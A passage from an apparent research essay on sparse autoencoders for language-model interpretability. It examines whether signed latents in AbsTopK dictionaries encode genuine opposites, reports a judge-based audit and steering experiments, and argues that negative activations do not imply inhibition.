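For each side of a latent, they collected 12 passages, eight from that side's strongest activations and four chosen at random from the rest. They marked the word on which the latent was active and removed anything that revealed the activation's sign or size. Two language models independently described the two sides from these passages, and then labeled them as opposites, on the same subject but not opposed, unrelated, or too unclear to classify.

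The judges also saw several comparison sets without knowing which was which:

- 30 pairs of sides taken from different latents at random
- 30 AbsTopK latents
- 30 pairs of latents from non-negative gated dictionaries that pointed in nearly opposite directions
- 12 items in which both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent
- 10 items with known answers

The judges agreed on 135 of the 150 latents and called only two of those 135 opposites (1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 4.7%). They called none of the random pairs opposites. The share they called unrelated was similar for every group.

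| What the judges compared | Share judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two sides of a sign-aware gated latent | 64% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 59% |
| Two nearly opposite non-negative latents | 63% |
| Sides of different latents, paired at random | 65% |

The judges were imperfect and may have missed some real oppositions. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They found passages from the same side of a latent to be related in only 75% of cases, and both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable in only 36% of the signed latents. But they correctly identified all four clear opposites among the items with known answers, and the same weaknesses applied to every group. The signed latents did not stand out from the random pairs, as they should have if opposition were common.

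One of the rare exceptions was a latent in Pythia's residual stream that activated with one sign on concrete, countable plural nouns and with the opposite sign on abstract plural nouns. Both judges independently described this contrast.

These results make the man/woman latent look unusual. Zhu and colleagues chose one example to show what AbsTopK can do, while the audit sampled latents systematically. However, the two studies used different models, and Zhu and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma and Qwen had many more latents active at a time than the audited ones, so the share of meaningful opposites might be higher there. Wieciech and colleagues' own hand-picked examples show how easy it is to read too much into such cases. One latent, which they presented as the kind of case that motivated their method, is positive in text about an education campaign called Parent Revolution and negative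 in text about media owned by Rupert Murdoch. It is hard to say in what sense these are opposites.

### Why unrelated features share a latent

Training rewards a dictionary for reconstructing activations with few latents, whatever the latents mean. If two features are rarely active together, putting them on opposite sides of one latent saves space. The cost depends on their directions. For two equally important features that never occur together, with a cosine of c (zero or below) between their directions, the best shared direction loses a fraction

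(1 + c) / 2

of their squared length. Exact opposites (c = −1) lose nothing, features with a cosine of −0.6 lose 20%, and perpendicular features lose half. Training should therefore prefer opposite directions, but a dictionary that is short of space may accept a worse match.

AbsTopK seems especially prone to this because it has no way to make a latent one-sided. In Wieciech and colleagues' experiments, 64% to 96% of its working latents were active about equally often in both directions, compared with under 1% to 29% for the sign-aware gated design. It would be surprising if as many features really had opposites as the AbsTopK figures suggest.

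### Turning one latent up and down

The positive and negative sides of a latent can have opposite effects on the model's output even when their meanings are unrelated. Wieciech and colleagues set each latent to seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, on 12 new passages of text. They recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed, and scored how the changes at the two extremes compared. A score of 1 means the two extremes have exactly opposite effects, and a score of −1 means they have the same effect.

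The signed gated latents averaged 0.83, with site averages from 0.52 to 0.97. AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Random directions of the same strength scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing in either direction mostly disrupted the model. The pairs of nearly opposite non-negative latents did no better than random directions, scoring between −0.38 and −0.71.

A signed latent therefore works as a dial, unlike a pair of non-negative latents, at least as matched here. This is useful for steering, but it doesn't require the two sides to have opposite meanings. Turning the Parent Revolution latent down could make certain words less likely, and turning it up could make the same words more likely, even if the model doesn't represent the two subjects as opposites. A researcher can also subtract a non-negative latent's direction from the residual stream, since only the dictionary's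 own activations have to be non-negative.

### Matching pursuit, and the case for non-negative codes

Other recent dictionaries appear to allow negative activations but may not. Matching pursuit, an older method, reconstructs the input one direction at a time. It finds the direction that best matches the input, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on what is left. In its textbook form, it picks the match with the largest absolute value, so a coefficient can be negative.

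Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, turned matching pursuit into a sparse autoencoder, but their version picks the direction with the largest signed match rather than the largest absolute match. If one direction matches by 2 and another by −5, it picks the one that matches by 2. Its coefficients are therefore positive as long as any direction matches positively. The companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), explains that the design is meant to capture features arranged in a hierarchy. *DB-KSVD* (2025) applied regular matching pursuit to Gemma 2 2B to scale up a classical dictionary-learning method. None of these papers was designed to study negative activations.

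On images of handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues also found that each of the four non-negative designs they tested had learned a latent whose direction is nearly opposite to the bias that the dictionary adds to every reconstruction. A positive activation of that latent offsets the bias, so these dictionaries can subtract without negative activations.

A stronger argument for non-negative codes is that few features may need both positive and negative activations. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derived how a non-negative dictionary should represent a single quantity. One latent is enough if the quantity is zero more than half the time, but if it is usually non-zero, the best solution is a pair of latents with opposite directions. AbsTopK could replace that pair with one signed latent.

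This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that opposite pairs in trained dictionaries were mainly among the most frequently active latents. There can't be many such latents, because if 64 are active on an average token, at most 640 can be active on more than 10% of tokens. That is 2% of a dictionary of 32,768 latents, and merging all of them in pairs into signed latents would save 320 latents, or 1%. Rarer features may also come in opposite pairs, but the audit gives little reason to expect many. The signed dictionaries that did well at half the width probably saved most of their space by keeping more latents alive and by letting unrelated features share a latent.

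Non-negative codes also make zero easier to interpret. Nelson and colleagues point out that zero in a TopK dictionary clearly means a concept is absent, which may help TopK in tests that remove a concept by setting its latent to zero. In a signed dictionary, setting a latent to zero removes whatever its positive or negative value represented. This is useful for removing gender if the two signs represent "man" and "woman", but less useful if they represent two unrelated subjects.

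### A negative activation is not inhibition

Suppose the man/woman latent has an activation of −4 on the word "woman". The model may have written a vector that points towards "woman" without inhibiting "man". A non-negative dictionary with a latent for that direction would represent the same vector with an activation of 4.

The choice of which side is negative is also arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both a latent's direction and its activation leaves their product unchanged, so another training run could make "woman" positive and "man" negative. For this reason, Nelson and colleagues treat two dictionaries as the same if they differ only in the order and signs of their latents. A negative activation therefore doesn't mean that the model is inhibiting a feature, since the sign can depend on the random seed used to train the dictionary.

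A latent with a negative activation can promote a token rather than suppress it. For example, if the activation is −4 and the latent's direction has a dot product of −0.5 with the token's unembedding direction, the latent raises that token's logit by 2.

Inhibition may not produce a negative activation. If a signed latent would have an activation of 3 and an earlier component pushes it down by 3, it ends up at zero, as it would in a non-negative dictionary. A push of 2.8 leaves 0.2, which a dead zone or a limit on the number of active latents would probably turn into zero. Only a push of more than 3 can produce a negative activation. A push of 5 leaves the latent at −2, but it would also be at −2 if the component had written −2 with nothing to inhibit.

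If a familiar name reduced Haiku's "can't answer" features to exactly zero, an attribution graph built with a signed dictionary would also leave them out, and researchers would still need a second prompt and an intervention to find them.
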